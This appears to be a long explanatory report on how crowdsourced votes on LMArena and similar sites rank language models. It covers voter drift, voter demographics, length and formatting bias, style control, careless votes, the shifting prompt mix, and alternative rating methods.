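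Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. These extra votes replaced decisive ones, while the share of ordinary ties stayed about the same. But when voters chose a winner, they preferred the stronger model as often as before. Its share of decisive votes averaged 66.5% in 2024, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a margin of error that allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction from January to August. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It dropped by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and later recovered part of the loss, but those figures come from few votes and a small set of early models.

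This difference makes sense if a voter has a minimum standard. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it, and otherwise picks the better one. A voter who raises the standard rejects more pairs but can still see which answer is better. Looking more closely for mistakes would have a similar effect, and we cannot tell from the votes which of the two has happened. Chen and colleagues use "pickier" for both changes.

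### Other explanations for the harsher votes

People might have asked harder questions in 2024, or companies might have changed how they ran supposedly frozen models. Arena also changed its voting page 56 times during the period, and its voters changed too. The researchers tested these explanations by correcting for such changes or by analyzing only votes that the changes should not have affected.

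| Possible explanation | Test | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Correct for language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 points |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to models | Use only models with public weights | 2.12 |
| Hidden changes to models | Use only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
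| Changes to the website | Use only trends between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Follow the same voters over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Follow the same voters on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| A few very active voters | Leave out the most active 1% | 1.65 |

The rise remained in every test in the table. It was smallest in the test of website changes, so those changes may account for part of the trend, though most periods between changes lasted only a few days and the estimate is imprecise. The evidence that harder prompts do not explain the rise is strong but incomplete, because the record contains labels for each prompt's difficulty but not its text. Prompts may have become harder in ways the labels missed.

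Individual voters became harsher over time, which is the best evidence that people themselves changed. An older explanation for falling product reviews, that enthusiasts buy first and more critical customers come later, cannot account for this. However, the researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in a household or office. Only 6% of these addresses appeared over a month or more, although they provided 29% of the votes.

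Voters who arrived later were also harsher. With each later month of arrival, the chance that a voter's first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points. These voters had probably used better AI systems elsewhere before visiting Arena. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually with experience.

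Still, the study cannot prove that better AI raised people's standards. The average strength of models on Arena increased almost in a straight line over the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily. The researchers suggest an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI systems for a while and then judge the same saved answers.

### What rising standards do to ratings

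Chen and colleagues counted ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side in their own ratings. Arena's policy does not specify how its official fit treats "both are bad" votes. If it does the same, models will look closer together as voters' standards rise and they choose "both are bad" more often. For example, ignoring ordinary ties, a model that wins 70% of decisive votes against another has an average score of 66.9% and a 122-point lead when 15.5% of votes are "both are bad". When that share rises to 23.3%, its score drops to 65.3% and its lead to 110 points, even though it still wins 70% of decisive votes.

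This shrinks rating gaps but does not put the weaker model ahead. A 10% change would reduce the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November 2026 by less than 3 points. The effect matters more for models that are far apart in rating and for pairs whose votes come from different years.

Arena voters came to demand more, but better models largely offset the effect on the overall share of battles in which voters rejected both answers. That share was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical model from May 2023. A company that left its model unchanged would have seen more rejections and might have thought the model had got worse.

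### Frozen models as a reference

Researchers can use frozen models to separate a change in voters from a change in one model. Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with the most votes over at least four months. For each model, they measured how much harsher voters had become each month on pairs without that model, and subtracted this from the model's own results.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 17% to 23% over several months in one model's battles, and by 5 points among the reference pairs. Only 1 of the model's 6 points needs an explanation specific to that model, such as a hidden update. In the real data, 17 of the 18 models had a clear rise before the correction. The correction reduced the average rise across all 18 from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a clear rise and one had a clear fall, so the method removes most of the shared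 change but does not work perfectly for every model.

The researchers recommend keeping a set of frozen models on a leaderboard for this purpose. Saved pairs of prompts and answers would be even better because they would also keep the questions the same. The researchers also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. A site should publish the uncorrected share of rejections too, since people's needs may really have grown, and a model that no longer meets them is less useful.

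The same frozen models could show whether the size of a rating point has changed. If two of them were 100 points apart in 2024 votes and the scale has not changed, they should be about 100 points apart in new votes. With a few thousand new votes, this check could detect a large change in the scale but not one of a few points.

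## Who votes and what they reward

The rules of chess determine who wins a game, whereas Arena relies on voters to pick the winner. An Arena score therefore measures how well a model pleases those voters, and a different group could rank the same models differently.

### What Arena has revealed about its voters

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. LMSYS expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. English made up 77% of the conversations at the time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, puts English at slightly more than half, with over 100 languages represented.

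The most detailed figures on location come from Arena's section for models that search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used network addresses to place 11,650 users in 136 countries. About 19% were in the United States, 10% in Russia, and between 5% and 6% each in Germany and China. A quarter of Arena's users work in software, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Arena's chief executive recorded in December 2025. About half of users log in.

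Some people vote many times. In the 2025 data, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session contained 118 votes. Regular visitors also cast a large share of the older votes that Chen and colleagues studied.

Outsiders can't work out how different groups voted. The main fields that LMArena lists for its 2025 data identify the session but not the voter, and none gives a country, age or occupation. The company may hold some of this information, since its *Privacy Policy* lists country, postal code and age among the personal data it covers.

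### Who comes and who votes

Arena's voters select themselves twice. They first choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, which someone happy with one chatbot has little reason to do, and then choose whether to vote. About half of the 24,000 conversations on the search section included a vote. Arena as a whole had passed 250 million conversations by December 2025, and the 9.2 million votes on its text board in November 2026 are less than 4% of that number. Much of this gap comes from visitors who chat with a single model and have nothing to vote on.

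The second step can distort a score even if the first does not. Suppose half of Arena's visitors are enthusiasts, who prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and half are casual users, who prefer A 40% of the time. If both groups voted at the same rate, A would get 55% of the votes and lead by 35 points. But if enthusiasts vote in half of their battles and casual users in a tenth of theirs, A gets 65% of the votes and leads by 108 points.

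According to Arena's FAQ, the leaderboard becomes more "reliable and representative" as users vote more. More votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they make the leaderboard more representative only if they come from the kinds of people who weren't voting before.

### When voters disagree

If model A wins 55% of its votes against model B, every voter may slightly prefer A, or the voters may form two equal groups, one choosing A 80% of the time and the other 30%. A leads by 35 points in both cases. But with two groups, A is 241 points better than B for the first and 147 points worse for the second, so the leaderboard ranks the two models in the wrong order for the second group. The lead also depends on who votes. If the second group grew to 60% of voters and each group's preferences stayed the same, A's share would fall to 50% and its lead would disappear.

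*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, extends this problem to a whole ranking. Its example has six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of users rank them from A to F and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A second population has ten different rankings, each held by a tenth of users, but votes between any two models split exactly as in the first. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks the models from A to F in both populations.

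Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first can choose only among the three models they like least.

The researchers propose a different ranking standard, local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one omitted model to everything on the list. A, B and C fail this test in the first population, because 40% of users prefer F to all three and the limit is 33%. The proposed method builds a list in rounds. A sample of users compares models, and the method adds models that suit many of them, sets aside the users who are now well served, and chooses the next models for those who remain.

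To test this, Haghtalab and colleagues used the 2025 Arena data to simulate 20 groups of users, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Users in each group ranked the top 20 models roughly as the votes in that category did. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the Bradley-Terry list failed the test for its top four and top five. With more variety inside each group, it failed only for the top five. The new method passed at every length. This suggests that Arena's ranking may leave out some sizable groups, though the simulated groups represent kinds of prompts rather than kinds of people.

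The method would be hard to use on Arena. It needs many comparisons from the same user, chosen based on that user's earlier answers, while Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. For a complete ranking, the upper bound on the share of users who prefer some model missing from the top k is about 64/k at best, which is more than 100% for a top ten. Readers would also have to interpret ranks differently, because second place could go to a model that most people dislike.

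### Panels with known members

Another approach is to recruit voters whose backgrounds are known and compare the groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* at Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Their leaderboard, HUMAINE, uses votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns before choosing a winner.

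The researchers fitted an overall strength for each of 28 models, plus an adjustment for each group of voters. They then weighted each group by its share of the population in census data. In the earlier example of enthusiasts and casual users, the same kind of weighting would bring A's score back from 65% to 55%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. It also led Arena in mid-2025, so a broader public agreed with Arena's crowd about the leader. Below first place in the overall ranking, models' ranks varied widely with voters' age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth, respectively, among those aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic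 groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly level, so some of the variation by age is chance, but chance should affect ranks within political and ethnic groups about as much.

Scale AI, a data-labeling company, runs a rival leaderboard called Showdown inside its own chat application. The application occasionally offers users a comparison between the model they are talking to and another one. Users can skip the comparison only before they see the answers, so their decision can't depend on what the answers contain. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 32% of voters live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree.

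Showdown's voters are much better educated than the general public, although Scale AI advertises the rankings as representative. They are also self-selected. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they volunteer, receiving free access to expensive models instead of pay.

GPT-5 Chat led Showdown in September 2025, 53 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini led Arena's overview page in October. The voters may not be the main reason for this difference, since Gemini was also first on Showdown before Scale AI corrected the scores for style.

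People in different professions also prefer different models on Showdown. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tested this on about 108,000 comparisons. Adding the voter's profession to the rating model improved its fit, even after they allowed for the topic of the prompt. Their test statistic was 305, where chance alone would give about 209. This is strong evidence that preferences differ by profession, but it doesn't measure how much they differ. On coding prompts, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. A quarter of Arena's users work in software, so its rankings could favour different models from those on a site with few programmers.

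A leaderboard can also restrict voting to experts, but then fewer people vote. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, started with 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, or about 200 each. One researcher's taste therefore affects the ranking far more than one visitor's does on Arena.

### The pull of length, formatting and tone

Voters on every site tend to prefer longer answers. On Showdown, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer may be more complete.

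Other preferences are harder to defend. When Miroyan and colleagues checked the citations in about 800 conversations with search models, they found that citations unrelated to the claim beside them were linked to winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as citations that supported it (0.285). Voters apparently rewarded the presence of sources without opening them.

Formatting has a smaller but steady effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 127,092 decisive votes from Compar:IA, the French government's voting site, in *What Wins a Vote?*. They controlled for which models wrote the answers and for 12 other features, such as length and headings. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. Between equal models, that is a win rate of 52.6%, or a bonus of 18 points. A more varied vocabulary added about 27 points, while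 easier reading made no clear difference.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that an assertive tone also biases people's ratings and that raters give too little weight to factual errors. Showdown's users favoured answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought.

### Style control

Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

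P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γx))

Here x is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. Each additional style feature has its own x and γ. The fit can separate style from strength because the same two models meet on many prompts, and either may write the longer answer. If the longer answer tends to win no matter which model wrote it, the fitted γ is larger. The published score is θ, an estimate of how the model would do if both answers had the same style.

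An analyst can treat the white pieces in chess the same way. White moves first and scores a little more than half the points, so the analyst adds a constant to White's rating in the formula. If White scores 54% between equal players, the constant is 28 rating points.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives the Arena team's measure of relative length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 600-token answer against a 300-token one thus counts the same as 200 against 100. Arena's published γ for length was 0.249 in 2024. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation on this measure therefore got a bonus of about 43 points, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place in November 2026.

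Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate project that rates models with the same formula. RSI Arena estimated the length effect at 0.17 in its first round of votes and 0.39 in its second, though both estimates were imprecise. LMArena found that style effects in its own votes stayed fairly stable over time.

The correction can move a model a long way. The table shows examples from Compar:IA's live leaderboard of 112 models in July 2026 and from the November 2025 update of Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which ranked 22.

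| Leaderboard | Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| Compar:IA | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Showdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (shared) | 12 |
| Showdown | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 1 (shared) |
| Showdown | DeepSeek R1 | 13 | 21 |

The result depends on which features the correction includes. In their own analysis of Compar:IA's votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting for formatting alone raised GPT-5.3 by 18 places, while correcting for formatting, length and language raised it by 43. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On Arena's board for questions about images, *VisionArena* (2024) found that style had a particularly large effect on votes for captions. If both models describe a picture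 correctly, voters may have little except style to judge.

### What style control cannot remove

A model's style, unlike a chess player's colour, is related to how good it is, because the model writes its own answers. A strong model may use headings because it has organised its answer well, and write more because it has covered more of the question. In that case, style control removes credit for real quality from the model's rating. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with more formatting tended to have higher uncorrected ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting won them undeserved votes or because better models format more. Correcting for style did not bring Compar:IA's ranking closer to the results of capability tests.

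An experiment could separate the two by showing people the same content in different styles. Until someone runs a large one, the researchers recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

Style control also can't correct for features that nobody has measured. Arena's original correction covers length, headings, lists and bold text, but not a confident tone, flattery or useless citations. A developer could still raise a model's score by training it to sound more certain.

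Finally, the correction uses one average effect for all votes. In a statistical model of Compar:IA votes that included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% after a single question but by only 7% after a longer conversation. The effect also varied by topic, from 15% for education to 64% for politics. An average correction is therefore too large for some votes and too small for others. It can favour models that are strong in the kinds of conversation where it overcorrects for their opponents' style.

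### Careless votes and expert checks

LMSYS checked Arena's votes by asking graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles again. The students did not know which models had written the answers, and spent three to five minutes on each battle checking facts. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS attributed most of the gap to voters who had made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

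The experts also saw larger differences between models than the users did. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 13B in 81% of the users' verdicts and in 87% and 89% of the two experts' verdicts. That gives it a lead of about 254 points with the users and between 329 and 370 with the experts. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of the users' verdicts and in 83% and 89% of the experts'. Random clicking by roughly a fifth to a quarter of users would be enough to explain the differences between users and experts in both matchups, though 160 battles give only a rough estimate.

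Random votes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. If 20% of votes are random, a model that would otherwise get 60% of the votes against a rival gets 58%, and its lead falls from 70 to 56 rating points. Careless voters do more harm when they share a bias. People who only glance at the answers may all pick the longer one, which can change the order.

Random voters are hard to catch, especially when two models are evenly matched, because a random click then looks like any other vote. LMSYS developed a filter that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It tested this on 25 people whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the filter caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. HUMAINE instead used an AI model to detect lazy messages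 during the conversation and removed people after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of participants, but HUMAINE paid its participants, and people who write careful messages can still vote carelessly.

More deliberate voting does not always change the result. At its default setting, the reasoning version of GPT-5 ranked only 19th of 22 on Showdown. Surprised, Scale AI asked people to write prompts specifically to test the model, then judge the answers. In 846 comparisons, GPT-5 still lost more often than it won against 11 of its 12 opponents.

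Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is almost twice as large. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes, and its article doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or who judged them. If every vote and every check had named a winner, random voting would have produced about 50% disagreement, so Surge AI's figure would make Arena's voters slightly worse than chance. That is hard to reconcile with LMSYS's results. In another small check, three experts agreed with users of the search section on 68% of 100 votes, excluding ties. Surge AI may have picked unusually difficult cases, or counted a vote as a disagreement when it considered the two answers tied.

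### The case for the crowd

Experts can check facts but don't always know what the user wanted. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intention behind it. Someone who asks for a wedding speech, for example, is the best judge of which draft they would be willing to read out. Some disagreement between users and experts therefore comes from different needs rather than mistakes by users.

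Arena's voters also judge without seeing the models' names, so a famous brand gets no direct advantage. LMArena says it uses anonymous battles, changing prompts and a rotating set of users to reduce bias. No single user has much influence, and a new model can collect thousands of votes within weeks.

Paying people to cast Arena's 9.2 million text votes would have cost about £21 million in wages at HUMAINE's rate. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, and a typical session took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25.

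A small panel could still make the large crowd's votes more useful. If Arena published the age, country and occupation of voters who agreed to share them, researchers could use a panel like HUMAINE's to check which groups are underrepresented and reweight the votes. Showdown already publishes separate rankings by profession, and Arena could ask for the profession of the users who log in, who are about half of the total.

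## Which prompts are asked

Arena voters make up their own tasks. A model's overall score is therefore an average over whatever people asked while the model was collecting votes, and two models can swap ranks because the mix of prompts changed.

Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B on coding prompts and 45% on casual ones. If 30% of prompts are about coding, A's overall share is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5%, and B leads by about 3 rating points. If coding rises to 40% of prompts, A's share is 51% and A leads by 7 points. A takes the lead once coding passes one third of prompts. A is the better choice for a programmer in either case, because it leads by 70 points on coding prompts.

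### How games handle changing conditions

Chess has the same problem in a milder form, since some players are much better at fast games than at slow ones. FIDE gives each player three ratings, for standard, rapid and blitz chess. In tennis, the official men's ranking combines results from all surfaces, but statisticians often calculate separate ratings for clay, grass and hard courts. Rafael Nadal won the French Open (clay) 14 times but Wimbledon (grass) only twice. In one mode of the shooter Counter-Strike 2, players have a separate rank for each map.

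Game companies also release patches that make some characters or weapons stronger and others weaker. Ratings usually carry over, so a player who specialises in a weakened character may lose points without playing any worse.

Separate ratings describe a player better, but each is based on fewer games. TrueSkill 2 reduces this problem by using a player's skill in other modes to help estimate their skill in a mode they have rarely played.

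In all these games, the organiser knows the conditions before play starts and can put each result on the right rating list. Arena has to work out what kind of task each prompt sets after the voter has written it.

### What people ask

Many of Arena's prompts are about software. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* uses an AI model to sort prompts into 23 fields, and a prompt can belong to more than one. About 28% of prompts fall under software and IT, 25% under writing and language, and 17% under science. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to sort the prompts that LMArena released in 2025, and also finds that about 30% concern programming and AI development.

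Even a large set of prompts can contain very few examples of a particular task. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6% of prompts ask for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an Arena sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. It adds that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which kept out long documents.

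About a third of Arena prompts count as "hard", meaning they meet at least six of seven criteria, such as problem-solving and technical accuracy. About 5.5% count as "expert", meaning an AI model judged them typical of someone with advanced knowledge of the field.

### How the mix has moved

The languages of the prompts have changed the most. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Arena's own decisions can also affect what people ask. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back at 6.2% by January 2025.

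LMArena (2025) reported that the shares of hard prompts and coding prompts grew between early 2024 and July 2025, while the shares of mathematics and creative writing prompts shrank. The share of prompts labeled "instruction following" also fell, but mostly because LMArena had switched to a stricter AI model for labeling them. Charts of the prompt mix over time are reliable only if the labeling method stays the same.

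A redesign of the site in May 2025 changed the task. After voting, users can now continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as part of the history, so a model may have to continue from a rival's text. Counting votes from these later rounds lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model.

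The mix moved again in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from converted chat sessions, whose prompts are longer and harder.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that two pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. This does little harm to the scores of models that are active at the same time, because random assignment gives them similar mixes of prompts. But a model that Arena retired in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English prompts from that year.

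Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model can affect a ranking when the mix of prompts changes. Four models met in 2,000 battles, the first half mostly on one task and the second half mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. When D retired halfway through, B ranked too high compared with the run in which D kept playing. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but real models rarely differ this much between tasks, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the distortion on Arena.

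### Repeated prompts

Arena examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 in *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. Many repeated prompts were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or well-known test questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Test questions became more common when a new model came out. People also often ask the same question several times in a row to compare different models' answers.

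Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, studied 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to the company. Removing duplicates within each month cut the total by 20% on average. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, which helps developers who train on old prompts.

Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 greetings among the prompts in the 2025 data. Voters named a winner on 79% of them, compared with 72.5% of all prompts. The researchers call these choices arbitrary. If the choices are random, they barely affect a model's overall win rate, since a model that wins 60% of other votes would still win 59.8% overall when 2.1% of prompts are greetings. But voters may prefer one model's way of saying hello. If that model won 80% of greetings against an otherwise equal rival, counting greetings would give it a lead of about 4 rating points.

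Arena says it removes duplicate greetings before calculating the rankings. In July 2025 it also introduced the limit on repeated prompts that cut about 10% of votes. Removing duplicates is a choice about how much each prompt should count. A rule based only on the text can't distinguish one person pasting in the same question fifty times from fifty people with the same spreadsheet problem, though the second case is better evidence of what people need.

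### Category and expert rankings

Arena's main remedy is to publish separate rankings by prompt type, language and professional field. In May 2026, after analysing more than 250,000 prompts, it also split its web development leaderboard by task (Arena, 2026).

A model's rank can vary widely between categories. Jung and colleagues compared the overall ranking with rankings in 53 categories. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, was above 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. Small categories have noisier rankings, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but MiniMax-M1 won 138 of its 168 decisive votes in mathematics, far more than chance would explain.

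Even a mathematics ranking is based on votes. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check answers to problems with a definite solution. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives a real case of the reversal in the opening example. In December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts, but Opus led by 105 on expert prompts. If the general scores cover all prompts, raising the expert share from 5.5% to about 10% would have tied the two models.

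Expert prompts also separate models more clearly when the number of votes is equal. In LMArena's comparison, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 56 on all prompts. But only one prompt in eighteen is expert, so a model's margin of error is about four times as wide on the expert leaderboard as on the overall one. The overall ranking therefore still separates most models better, though on a different mix of tasks.

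LMArena also tried weighting eight professional fields equally, so that law counted as much as software. The table compares the top five models' scores in that ranking with their scores on expert prompts in late 2025.

| Model | Eight fields, equal weight | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1450 ±5 | 1465 ±12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1445 ±7 | 1484 ±17 |
| o3 | 1441 ±5 | 1444 ±12 |
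| GPT-5 (high) | 1440 ±7 | 1461 ±17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 1439 ±11 | 1501 ±26 |

Sonnet was 11 points behind Gemini in the first ranking and 36 points ahead in the second. Gemini's lead is within the margin of error, but Sonnet's probably isn't.

Arena defines the categories for its category rankings, and an AI model labels the prompts. Weighting the categories equally is no more neutral than weighting them by their natural share of prompts, because software would count twice if Arena split it into two fields.

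A leaderboard site can let readers choose their own weights for different kinds of prompts. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which a user selects categories, sets their importance and sees a new ranking. Someone building a tutoring app could drop the programming prompts and give more weight to explanations for teenagers. The researchers tried the interface in interviews with ten practitioners, so there is no evidence yet that people who use it pick better models. Changing the weights also can't add prompts that Arena's users seldom write.

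### A ranking for each prompt

Categories become too small long before they match one person's needs. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL, which would require around a million votes in total. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, instead predicts a ranking from the text of a prompt. It replaces the fixed strengths in the Bradley-Terry model with strengths that depend on the prompt z:

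P(A beats B on z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA(z) − θB(z)))

To estimate these strengths, the researchers took a small language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a strength for every model on the leaderboard. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models. The method uses votes on similar prompts, so it can rank models for a prompt nobody has asked before.

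One version also makes better use of "both are bad" votes by adding an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of zero. The chance that a voter rejects both answers is then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^θA + e^θB)

A pair of strong models should rarely get this verdict. "Both are bad" therefore lowers the estimated strength of both models.

Using the prompt greatly improved predictions on 41,507 votes that the researchers had kept out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best version of the new method improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. Tang and colleagues found that more complicated rating systems predicted Arena votes no better than one number per model, but none of those systems used the prompt. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also found that a single ranking is a poor guide to individual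 votes, and that votes are much more consistent within one language. Language affects both the task and who is voting, so this result doesn't show which of the two matters more.

Frick and colleagues also built routers, programs that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. They entered four on Arena in January 2025. All four scored above the best single model available to them, which had 1364 points, and the top one reached 1389. The top router may have been lucky, since the researchers could not otherwise explain why it beat two larger versions. Still, all four results suggest that different models are best for different prompts. Arena now offers its own router, called Max, to people who use the site for ordinary chat.

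To rank models for a company, the method predicts how often each model would beat each other model on the company's prompts, averages the results and fits one set of scores to them. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts produced a ranking close to one based on thousands of votes. The company's choice of prompts determines how much weight each kind of prompt gets. But Arena's voters still decide what counts as a good answer, and the predictions may be poor for specialised work that is rare on Arena. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds confidence intervals to rankings for different kinds of prompt, which would help a company see when there is too little evidence to rely on a ranking.

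### Ratings that ignore copies

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted a ranking that would stay the same however often a prompt was repeated. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat evaluation as a game with three players:

- The prompt player chooses a prompt.
- The "king" and the "rebel" each choose a model to answer it.
- A judge compares the answers. The king gains what the rebel loses, except that the rebel gets the lowest possible payoff for choosing the same model as the king.
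- The prompt player gains when the judge clearly prefers one answer, no matter which.

The researchers then calculate an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A model's rating is the payoff the king would get by always choosing that model, minus the king's payoff at the equilibrium. A prompt's weight depends on how much the prompt player uses it, not on how often it appears in the data.

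Such a game can have many equilibria, and the usual way of choosing one starts from equal weight on every entry. With one copy of prompt X and nine of prompt Y, Y would start with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead measure whether prompts lead to the same results for every pair of models and give those that match a single shared weight, so X and Y each start with half.

They tested this on 500 hard Arena prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the new ranking was close to an Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly, as someone trying to manipulate a ranking might. With 250 copies, Gemini fell far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the new one even with 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, and the ranking changed gradually when near-copies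 were added.

Using Gemini as the judge may have favoured Gemini, but that doesn't explain why copies affected one ranking and not the other. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt. This small test took about 544,000 AI judgments, whereas Arena usually gets one human vote per prompt. Liu and colleagues say it would be hard to go beyond tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models. Arena has hundreds of models.

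The method also replaces the crowd's weights with the researchers' own. They chose to reward prompts that separate strong models, so an obscure puzzle that divides those models may count for much more than a common request they all handle well. That suits a developer looking for weaknesses, but someone choosing a model for everyday email would be better served by a ranking that gives common requests more weight.

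## Testing many versions and publishing the best

Anyone who has several ratings and shows only the highest will tend to look stronger than they are, even if every game was honest. With a K-factor of 20, luck alone moves an Elo rating about 40 points up or down from its correct value. If a player who deserves 1500 keeps five accounts, the highest of the five ratings would be about 1547 on average.

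### Second accounts in games

Gamers call extra accounts "smurfs". According to PC Gamer's *Valve banned 90,000 smurf accounts from Dota 2*, experienced players create them to avoid equally skilled opponents, or to cheat and abuse people without lasting consequences. Players can also use a smurf to abandon a disappointing rating and start again.

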